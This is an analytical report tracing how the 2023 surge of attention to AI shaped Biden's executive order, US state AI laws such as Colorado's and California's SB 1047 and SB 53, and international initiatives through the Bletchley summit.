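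On 21 July the White House confirmed that it was developing an order, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). Zients named biosecurity, cyberattacks, scams, loss of privacy and discrimination among the main dangers. So officials were already worried about biosecurity and cyberattacks, which the order would cover in section 4, on safety and security.

Biden reviewed the text with his aides on 26 October, in a meeting that lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had told his staff they could not move "at a normal government pace". He signed the order on 30 October, after the summer deadline but only seven months after Prabhakar's demonstration. By comparison, NIST had taken well over a year to produce its voluntary framework. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their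 tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

Officials described Biden's own motives mostly in terms of capability shock. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and that he had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard a cloned voice. Biden gave priority to labels and watermarks because of the possibility of fakes. He also thought that government had acted too late on social media. One weekend he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about, so a president can evidently come to fear losing control of AI without an open letter.

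None of these accounts mentions the pause letter or the extinction statement. This is only weak evidence that the letter and statement did not matter, because a White House would rather present the president as far-sighted than as responding to a campaign. Labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also pressed officials to deal with existing harms, which helps to explain why the order is so broad.

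Barack Obama also contributed to the order. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan* reports that he held video meetings with White House staff at Biden's request and helped persuade companies to accept tests of their models. An aide quoted in Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* said Obama raised both national security and bias with industry leaders.

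### How much did RAND contribute?

The most specific claim about who shaped section 4 concerns RAND. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had also worked there, in the science office and on the National Security Council.

Senator Ted Cruz set out the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a Politico report from December 2023 that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. He also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged helping with the order days before Biden signed it, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Cruz, the order "captures all six" of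 the recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

The recommendations are in Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Most of them went further than the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners must report large clusters; cloud companies would report foreign customers only |
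| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Developers must tell the government what security they have |
| Independent reviewers assess these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers share test results; nobody gains the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour |
| DNA suppliers and makers of DNA machines must know their customers | Officials encourage customer checks |
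| Suppliers must screen all but the shortest pieces of DNA | Officials encourage screening, and federal research grants require it |

Cruz is right about the subjects of at least five recommendations, but the order adopted much weaker versions of them. It required owners to report a cluster only if its capacity was equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training, ten times the size in Alstott's example. His testimony does not include the order's lower threshold for biological models.

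These differences are not strong evidence against RAND's influence. A president can't create a full approval system for AI models without Congress, so government lawyers might have weakened the recommendations even if officials had accepted every one.

The bigger problem with Cruz's argument is that officials were already writing the order when Alstott testified. Suppose, using invented numbers, the probability of a match this close was 0.8 if section 4 depended on RAND's advice and 0.6 if officials were going to include these provisions anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance that RAND was necessary to only 57%.

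The probability of a match without RAND is as high as 0.6 because Alstott had recently worked in the same offices as the people drafting the order and probably shared many of their views, and because the companies' commitments in July had already covered tests for biological and cyber risks. If officials had been starting from nothing in September, that probability might have been only 0.1. The ratio would then be 8, and the chance that RAND was necessary would be 89%. The value of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on what officials had already written by September, which can't be inferred from the match.

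The shared figure of 10^26 is stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the shared subjects, because there are many possible thresholds. But it was also an obvious choice. Wake Up To Politics quotes the journalist Timothy Lee's report of a rumour that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. Officials who wanted a round number that would exempt existing models but cover the next generation would have found 10^25 too low and 10^27 probably too high. If the chance of choosing 10^26 was 90% with RAND's advice and 30% without it, the likelihood ratio is 3. That ratio bears only on where the number came from, since officials could have set a different threshold without RAND.

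The public dates don't show who copied whom, either. Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed the order, but if RAND's staff were already exchanging drafts with the White House, he could have taken the figure from a government draft, or he and the White House could both have taken it from someone else.

Matheny's acknowledgement is good evidence that RAND helped, and much stronger evidence than the match. But it doesn't show that the order would have lacked the reporting duty without RAND, because officials often ask outside experts to write text for something they have already decided to do.

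Dated drafts could settle most of this:

- An outline from before RAND's first contact that already contained a reporting duty would show that the duty did not come from RAND. If the duty first appeared in a file that RAND sent, Cruz's case would be much stronger.
- The earliest file containing 10^26 would show whether the number went from RAND to the White House or the other way.
- Versions of section 4 from before and after RAND's contribution would show which words it changed.
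- A draft from before December 2022 would show how much of the order existed before the surge.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. The public can't request the Biden White House's own files until January 2030, because presidential records are closed to public requests for five years after a president leaves office. Some confidential advice can remain closed for several more years.

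### An opportunity and the people ready for it

The surge may have given officials the opportunity to issue a sweeping order in 2023, and people who already had plans may have decided much of what went into it. Both claims can be true, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, but they are easy to confuse and need different evidence.

The evidence that the 2023 surge created the opportunity for the order is fairly strong. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar all treated the new AI products as a reason to hurry, and only a president's personal interest could have set so many agencies to work at once. The table of clauses is good evidence that the order drew on earlier plans, at least for civil rights, standards and cloud customers.

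The evidence is more mixed for the plans of people worried about catastrophe. On 19 April 2023, three months before the White House confirmed its order, Alstott sent contacts at a network of policy groups a detailed proposal to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's October article. He therefore had a plan before the testimony, but there is no evidence here that he had one before ChatGPT. Biden's order does not include licensing, so the plan failed on that point.

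Other preparations do date from before the surge. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in government and think tanks. By October 2023 the three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing scheme. Other fellows had worked or were working at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

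Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Politico did not connect any of the fellows with the drafting of Biden's order, so their presence is better evidence of who was available when Congress became interested in AI than of who wrote section 4.

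Open Philanthropy funded RAND later, giving it $5.5 million for work on advanced AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND denied that the grants affected its recommendations. Alstott's views can largely be explained without them, since he had worked on AI and biosecurity in government.

The surge mattered far more for some clauses than for others. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If an order on civil rights and agencies' use of AI had a 95% chance of being issued by the end of Biden's term with the surge and a 75% chance without it, the probability that the surge was necessary would be 20/95, or 21%. If a duty to report large training runs had a 60% chance with the surge and a 6% chance without it, that probability would be 54/60, or 90%.

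ChatGPT probably determined the order's timing. The loss-of-control language in section 4 probably came from people who feared catastrophe, but many of them already had contacts in government and did not need an open letter to be heard. The order might well have come out at the same time, with most of the same clauses, without the public warnings. If no specialists had worried about catastrophe, section 4 would probably have been shorter and focused more on fakes and cyberattacks.

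### What outlived the revocation

Zients said in July 2023 that the administration's actions would need legislation to last. Congress passed no law preserving the reporting duty, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Six weeks earlier, Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" under the new administration. He expected disagreement mainly over how the order applied AI policy to domestic agencies.

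By the time the order was revoked, agencies had done most of what Biden had asked. Buchanan said that they had met every deadline, and as early as January 2024 the White House celebrated their progress in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Revocation ended the order's legal duties but could not undo the publication of reports and technical guides.

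The clauses fared very differently:

- **Training runs and test results:** the federal duty to report them ended. In late 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was describing the information that companies shared with the federal government as voluntary.
- **The 10^26 figure:** it lasted longer than the duty. Biden's officials used it again in the short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025, and California's legislators put it in SB 53 later that year.
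- **Gene-synthesis screening:** it survived in principle. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework written under Biden's order, as part of an order on the safety of biological research.
- **Cloud customers:** Order 13984 was a separate order, so revoking Biden's left it in place, without the added reports on AI training.
- **Agencies' own use:** Trump's budget office rewrote Biden's guidance in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* compares how their council, created in 2024, has worked under the two presidents.
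- **Civil rights:** Trump revoked the racial equity order on the same day as the AI order, and his administration did not adopt the Blueprint's approach.

A provision's long history therefore did not guarantee its survival. The civil rights clauses were among the best prepared in the order but also among those the new administration liked least. By contrast, screening DNA for pathogens and checking foreign cloud customers had supporters in both parties.

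Government review of new models returned in 2026 in voluntary form. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An official later said the administration had finished the framework for these reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

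This lets officials examine a model before its release, while Biden's order only gave them the developer's test results. But a company can refuse, which the order did not allow.

The resemblance is not enough to show that the 2026 order resulted from the 2023 one. Models had become much better at cyberattacks by 2026, which could have led any administration to ask for early access. A more plausible link is the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST just after Biden signed his order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine models before release, and it continued under Trump with a new name. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the 2026 order largely extends existing industry practice to more federal agencies. If that is right, the surge helped create a practice that the Trump administration later adopted, though the new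 cyber risks probably explain why it did so in 2026.

The administration has continued to prefer voluntary agreements. When it announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

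## US state AI bills of 2024

State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and passed about 100 of them. The 2023 surge can't explain all of these laws in the same way, because some amended statutes from before ChatGPT and others had no predecessor in any state.

### How many bills there were

Hatz and colleagues report that 191 state AI bills were introduced in 2023 and 14 were enacted. They say the number introduced was up 440% on 2022, which implies about 35 bills that year. The count comes from BSA, a trade association of software companies. Other organisations get quite different totals.

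MultiState, which tracks bills for businesses, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI legislation. According to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the definition includes study groups, self-driving cars and facial recognition. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from CAID, a data centre at the University of Denver, counts only "core" bills, whose main subject is AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) for bills aimed at the private sector. Stanford HAI counts a law only if its final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". *Regulating AI* (2026) gives Stanford HAI's figures for 2016 and 2024. New York University's count, in Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, leaves out laws on data centres.

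| Counter | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | about 35 in 2022, 191 in 2023 | 14 in 2023 |
| MultiState | under 200 in 2023, 634 in 2024, 1,208 in 2025, 1,561 by March 2026 | 99 in 2024, 144 in 2025 |
| CAID | 64 in 2022, 328 in 2023, 657 in 2025; 2,736 in all since 2019 | not given |
| NCSL, private sector only | 86 in 2023, 589 in 2025 | not given |
| Stanford HAI | not given | 1 in 2016, under 10 in 2020, 131 in 2024, 150 in 2025 |
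| New York University | not given | 159 in 2025, 109 by 1 July 2026 |

Differing definitions explain much of the disagreement between the counts. MultiState's count includes deepfake laws that use only the term "synthetic media", while Stanford's leaves them out. Procedure also affects the totals, because New York often needs two matching bills to make one law, and MultiState counts both as introduced but only one as enacted.

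The trackers also disagree about when the growth happened, which matters more for judging the surge. CAID, which uses a narrow rule, counted more bills than MultiState in 2023 but about half as many in 2025. CAID's count rose fivefold in 2023 and then doubled over the next two years, while MultiState's rose at least sixfold over those two years. MultiState selects bills based on what its clients care about, so some of the later growth in its count may reflect growing client interest.

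Comparing 2022 with 2023 exaggerates the rise, as it does for Congress. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years, and most other states start their two-year sessions in those years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. But the session calendar could hardly produce a fivefold increase. Most legislatures convene in January and stop accepting new bills within a few months, so legislators had probably filed most of the 2023 bills before the pause letter came out in late March. ChatGPT therefore probably contributed much more to the first jump than the organised warnings did.

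### Sorting the bills by lineage

One can trace a law's origins by starting from its final text and checking which statute it amends, whose definitions it copies, and who brought it to the legislature. If those origins predate November 2022, the surge did not create the idea.

**Deepfakes** are one of the clearest cases of states regulating AI before 2023. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or sway the result. The same year, California banned deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election, and let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The election ban was temporary, and California legislators extended it in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 they passed a broader ban that began 120 days before an election, and in 2025 a federal judge struck it down on free-speech grounds.

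**Hiring** laws are about as old. Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, which it began to enforce in July 2023. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains that states and cities acted because a bill on the subject had stalled in Congress. In 2024 Illinois banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

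**Privacy** laws reached AI through profiling, the use of personal data to predict how somebody will behave. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, California voters approved a ballot measure that required a new agency to write rules on automated decisions. Those rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies will have to notify people before using AI to make a significant decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human.

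**Performers' likeness** was already a subject of state law before AI made it urgent. A 1984 Tennessee law protected people's names and images from commercial use without permission. In March 2024 the state passed the ELVIS Act, which extended the protection to voices and allowed lawsuits against people who distribute software designed mainly to clone them. By then, musicians had heard convincing AI imitations of famous singers. The amendment probably would not have passed without the new AI products that came with the surge, but it did not depend on fear of extinction.

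States had begun to regulate **government use** of AI before 2024. Colorado regulated police and official use of facial recognition in 2022, according to CAID. Connecticut's SB 1103 of 2023 is more typical of the later laws. IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023) recounts that the bill was ambitious at first, but the enacted version mostly placed duties on state agencies, which had to check that their AI systems did not discriminate.

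That leaves **catastrophic risk**, which had no state law at all before 2025. California's SB 1047 is the bill to trace for that lineage.

Deepfakes and cloned voices became urgent because anyone could suddenly make them cheaply. Legislators could describe a harm that a product on sale was already causing, often to people they knew. The harms in SB 1047, such as a model helping to kill large numbers of people, had not happened, so somebody had to persuade legislators that they might. Whether the harm was already happening is therefore a fairly good test of whether generative tools or warnings made a topic urgent. The test works less well for discrimination. That harm was real but older than both ChatGPT and the warnings, and the 2021 email experiment found that a good story about it could already interest legislators.

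### Colorado's law and what ChatGPT added

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies using such systems would have to manage the risks, review the systems every year for discrimination, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the House passed it by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but worried it would stifle a growing industry.

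Most of the law's precursors predate ChatGPT. In 2021 Colorado banned insurers from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored SB 24-205, had also worked on the state's privacy law, and got to know James Maroney, a Connecticut senator working on a privacy law there. Maroney told an IAPP conference in 2023 that the idea for a multistate group on AI came out of his conversations with Rodriguez. Connecticut passed its privacy law in 2022, so at least their contact began before the surge.

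Maroney announced plans for the group in May 2023. More than 60 legislators began meeting that September, and by the autumn of 2024 there were over 200, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded by companies and foundations, organised the meetings. Maroney's own broad AI bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 but never got a vote in the House because the governor threatened a veto (Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024)). It still became the model for Colorado's bill.

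The other model was the EU AI Act. *Colorado and Virginia Legislators Discuss Approaches to AI* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Rodriguez said Colorado's risk-based approach came largely from the Act, whose high-risk rules date from the Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal also has a counterpart to Colorado's duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, which is the clause in the state's law that sounds most like a response to ChatGPT.

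Maroney's stated reasons also point to discrimination. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, he argued for SB 1103 by citing hiring algorithms that discriminated by age and lending algorithms that charged higher interest rates based on race (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *State Senators James Maroney and Saud Anwar Commit to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His colleague mentioned ChatGPT in passing in the same press release, but Maroney did not. Two years later, Maroney opened a newspaper article with the chatbot's launch (Maroney, *Make CT a leader in responsible AI innovation*, 2025). By then he was trying to win over the public, so the earlier statement is probably the better guide to why he took up AI regulation.

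ChatGPT's main contribution seems to have been to bring in other legislators. A group that grew from 60 to 200 members in about a year could introduce similar bills in many states at once, and only one had to pass to become the first law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill like Colorado's had a 20% chance of passing in any one state. If legislators in five states tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67%. The four extra attempts would add 47 percentage points, so their probability of necessity for there being any such law by the end of 2024 would be 47/67, or 70%.

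Despite this attention, the bills seldom passed. Legislators introduced about a dozen similar bills in 2025, and none became law. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In Texas, legislators removed most of the private-sector duties from a broad AI bill before passing it. The surge seems to have done much more to get laws against algorithmic discrimination proposed than to get them enacted.

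Colorado's law never took effect. In 2025 legislators could not agree on how to narrow it, so they delayed it until June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. Enforcement was on hold by early May 2026, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

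The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It replaces the risk-management programmes and yearly reviews with notices. A company must tell people that it uses AI in a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the AI's part in it, and they can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Business groups still object to the details. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which gave companies nothing firm to plan around.

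### SB 1047 and its descendants

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of a bill on the safety of advanced AI in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose and lobby for it. SB 1047's sponsors were Encode Justice (a youth group concerned with AI), Economic Security Project Action, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

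The advocates helped write the bill, which is much better evidence of influence than a meeting or a donation. Wiener had no older state law to amend, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was the one in Biden's order. Catastrophic-risk advocacy was almost certainly necessary for a bill with this content in 2024. ChatGPT was probably necessary too, because it is hard to imagine both houses of the legislature passing such a bill if their members had never used a chatbot.

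Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. That day he also announced that a group of experts would advise the state on what to do instead. In their June 2025 report, they warned of biological and nuclear misuse, according to Stanford HAI, and proposed transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

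| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, publish it and follow it |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Forbidden | No ban |
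| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 is clearly based on SB 1047. It has the same author, the same threshold and several of the same duties, and MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* puts it and New York's RAISE Act in a category of their own. But Newsom's experts also influenced the bill. They encouraged its reliance on disclosure, which had been only one part of SB 1047, and gave Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a reason to sign SB 53. Companies also had less to object to, since the leading ones were already publishing safety policies. Without SB 1047, California might well have passed a transparency law for large models by 2027 or so, but probably not in 2025.

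Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, as in SB 1047. The RAISE Act therefore seems to draw on SB 1047 both directly and through SB 53.

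Illinois joined them in 2026 with a law that also requires yearly outside audits, one of the duties California had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker had signed it by early September, according to a Chinese-language report (葉 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. The veto therefore delayed the first of these laws by a year and weakened it, but did not stop states from passing them.

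### What share of the 2024 laws concerned catastrophe?

MultiState describes the California and New York laws of 2025 as the first AI safety measures that any state enacted, so none of the 99 state AI laws it lists from 2024 put safety duties on developers over the risk that their models might cause a catastrophe.

A looser rule would count any law that mentions mass harm. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, under which state emergency officials study how generative AI might threaten power, water and other vital systems, including attacks that could cause mass casualties. Counting it gives 1 law in 99, or about 1%. The loosest rule would add every law that set up a study group, since such a group could discuss catastrophe. MultiState found that 19% of the 2025 laws imposed no duties, many of which set up study groups, so this rule might have produced a figure in the teens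 for 2024, though that figure would mostly measure how often legislators put off a decision.

The choice of denominator also matters once there are laws to count. The two safety laws, one from California and one from New York, were 1.4% of the 144 AI laws that states passed in 2025, but 7% of the 28 that put duties on private developers or users of AI. The starting year matters too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* covers 276 state laws related to AI and starts in 2023 because the institute thinks ChatGPT influenced legislative sessions from then on. That is reasonable for a survey of recent law, but it leaves out the predecessors from 2019 to 2022, which makes the surge look more original than it was.

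Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score each policy on five aims, including safety and civil rights, instead of assigning it to a single category. Colorado's law might earn some safety points on such a scale even though it has nothing to do with catastrophe, so total safety points would be a poor measure of what the warnings achieved.

The best estimate for 2024 is therefore about 1%, though zero is also defensible. Deepfakes were a far more common subject, accounting for 46% of the laws in 2025, and dozens of states had already acted on them in 2024. The catastrophic-risk laws still matter, because SB 53 covers the companies that build the most powerful models in the world, while many of the other laws cover a single profession or agency. But they are too few for the warnings to explain the number of state AI laws.

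### Washington tries to override the states

In 2025 Republican senators tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill on 1 July. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order exempted laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

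States kept passing AI laws. Brennen counts 109 new ones by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, but they came from 29 states instead of 39. Federal pressure may have discouraged some states, though four that legislate in odd years had no regular session in 2026, which could explain part of the drop. The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

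Federal officials have targeted both lineages traced above. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

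The bigger threat to SB 53 and similar state laws comes from Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting new duties on developers in openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

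By late November no such bill had become law, and Trahan was now proposing instead that federal rules be a minimum, with states free to keep any law that protected people more. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the plan's chances, but nobody has settled who would decide whether a state's law is more protective.

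## International AI initiatives of 2023

Governments schedule most international meetings far in advance. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, would have met in Hiroshima in May 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The meeting itself is therefore no evidence that the surge mattered, though a change to its planned agenda may be. The surge is much more likely to have caused a meeting that no government had planned beforehand, such as the Bletchley summit.

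The table sorts six initiatives by what already existed on 30 November 2022.

| Initiative | What existed before ChatGPT | What the surge probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | A committee (2019), then a mandate and first draft (2022) | Very little |
| US declaration on military AI | Pentagon principles (2020), plans for the conference | Perhaps how many countries endorsed it |
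| G7 Hiroshima process | The summit's place and date | Agenda |
| UN advisory body on AI | A proposal (2020) | Speed |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Position papers (2021 and 2022), plans for the forum | Timing and prominence |
| Bletchley summit | A recommendation that ministers had not taken up (2018) | Existence |

### Work that was already under way

Governments had agreed on general principles for AI years before the surge. In May 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles calling for AI to be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them the next month. Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint research, which fifteen founding members launched in 2020. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. None of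 these initiatives is binding or focuses on the most powerful models, but they gave later negotiators shared terms and several institutions to work through.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, had gone furthest towards a treaty. A committee it set up in 2019 concluded in December 2020 that a treaty was feasible. A successor committee started work in 2022 and had a first draft by that summer. Its deadline was November 2023, but ministers did not adopt the convention until May 2024, so there is no sign that the surge sped it up. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as the committee had intended from the start.

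The US State Department released its political declaration on military AI on 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release and a month before the pause letter. It did so at a conference in The Hague that the Dutch government had been planning since 2022. The warnings of 2023 came too late to have caused the declaration, and ChatGPT almost certainly didn't cause it either, since much of the content follows ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. About thirty countries had endorsed the declaration by early November, when Vice President Harris promoted it in London. The surge may have helped persuade some of them, but collecting endorsements usually takes months anyway.

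### New business for scheduled meetings

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, chose Hiroshima for the 2023 G7 summit in May 2022, mainly to draw attention to nuclear disarmament. Japan's digital plans for its year as G7 chair centred on moving data freely across borders. In April 2023, Sam Altman visited Kishida in Tokyo, and in May the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process" on generative AI. Japan had not planned to focus on generative AI, so without the surge the G7 would almost certainly not have started a process on it in 2023.

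The leaders suggested discussing governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. According to Verdict, they also wanted guardrails to protect human rights and personal data. These concerns were about products people already used, which suggests that ChatGPT mattered more at this stage than talk of extinction.

By the time the G7 published its code of conduct for developers on 30 October, its list of dangers had grown to include biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The American companies' voluntary commitments of July had included both. The leaders' original mandate did not require the G7 to cover catastrophic risks, so these probably entered its work through Washington and the companies.

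The surge seems to have revived a stalled plan at the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres said in his 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation that he would create an advisory body on AI, but he did not appoint its 39 members until October 2023. In June 2023, he told reporters that the loudest alarms were coming from AI's own developers, who had compared the danger with nuclear war, and that the world should take them seriously. He was plainly referring to the extinction statement, published less than two weeks earlier. His remarks are some of the best evidence that the statement reached a world leader, although ChatGPT alone might have been enough to make him revive the plan.

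The UN also had reason to act because many countries were left out of the other initiatives. In 2024, its advisory body reported that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. A series of meetings among rich countries made it more urgent for the UN to speak for the rest, so the surge may have affected the UN partly through the other initiatives.

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. He had raised the possibility of a 2023 forum shortly before ChatGPT's release, and China had submitted position papers to the UN on military AI in 2021 and on AI ethics in November 2022. The idea of a 2023 forum and China's interest in global AI rules therefore both predated the 2023 surge of attention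 to AI risk.

The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on risk, which is consistent with a response to the surge. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the disruption of AI supply chains, which is a complaint about American policy. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi announced the initiative, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. Xi had good reasons to present China as the defender of poorer countries' access to AI, whether or not he worried about extinction.

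### How Britain came to host a summit

In April 2018, more than five years before the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee recommended that the UK government convene a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. In its reply that June, the government described its new AI bodies and a support package worth up to £950 million, but did not take up the idea of a summit.

The committee wanted a meeting on a common framework for the ethical development of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), quotes the committee's view that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Its proposal is therefore a precedent for meeting in London, but not for the subject of the 2023 summit.

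Four and a half years without a summit is useful but limited evidence of what would have happened without the surge. If Britain had a 50% chance each year of taking up the committee's idea, the chance of reaching November 2022 without a summit would have been about 4%. With a 20% chance each year, it would have been 37%. These yearly chances are invented, but they suggest that a summit was probably not imminent before ChatGPT, though it might well have come within a decade.

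Even after ChatGPT came out, the government did not at first treat AI as an emergency. The main steps in 2023 were:

- **March:** ministers published a white paper calling it "premature" to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT.
- **April:** they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to give Britain its own capabilities and encourage the adoption of safe models.
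- **19–21 May:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima.
- **24 May:** Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records.
- **30 May:** the extinction statement came out.
- **7 June:** Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington.
- **1–2 November:** the summit took place.

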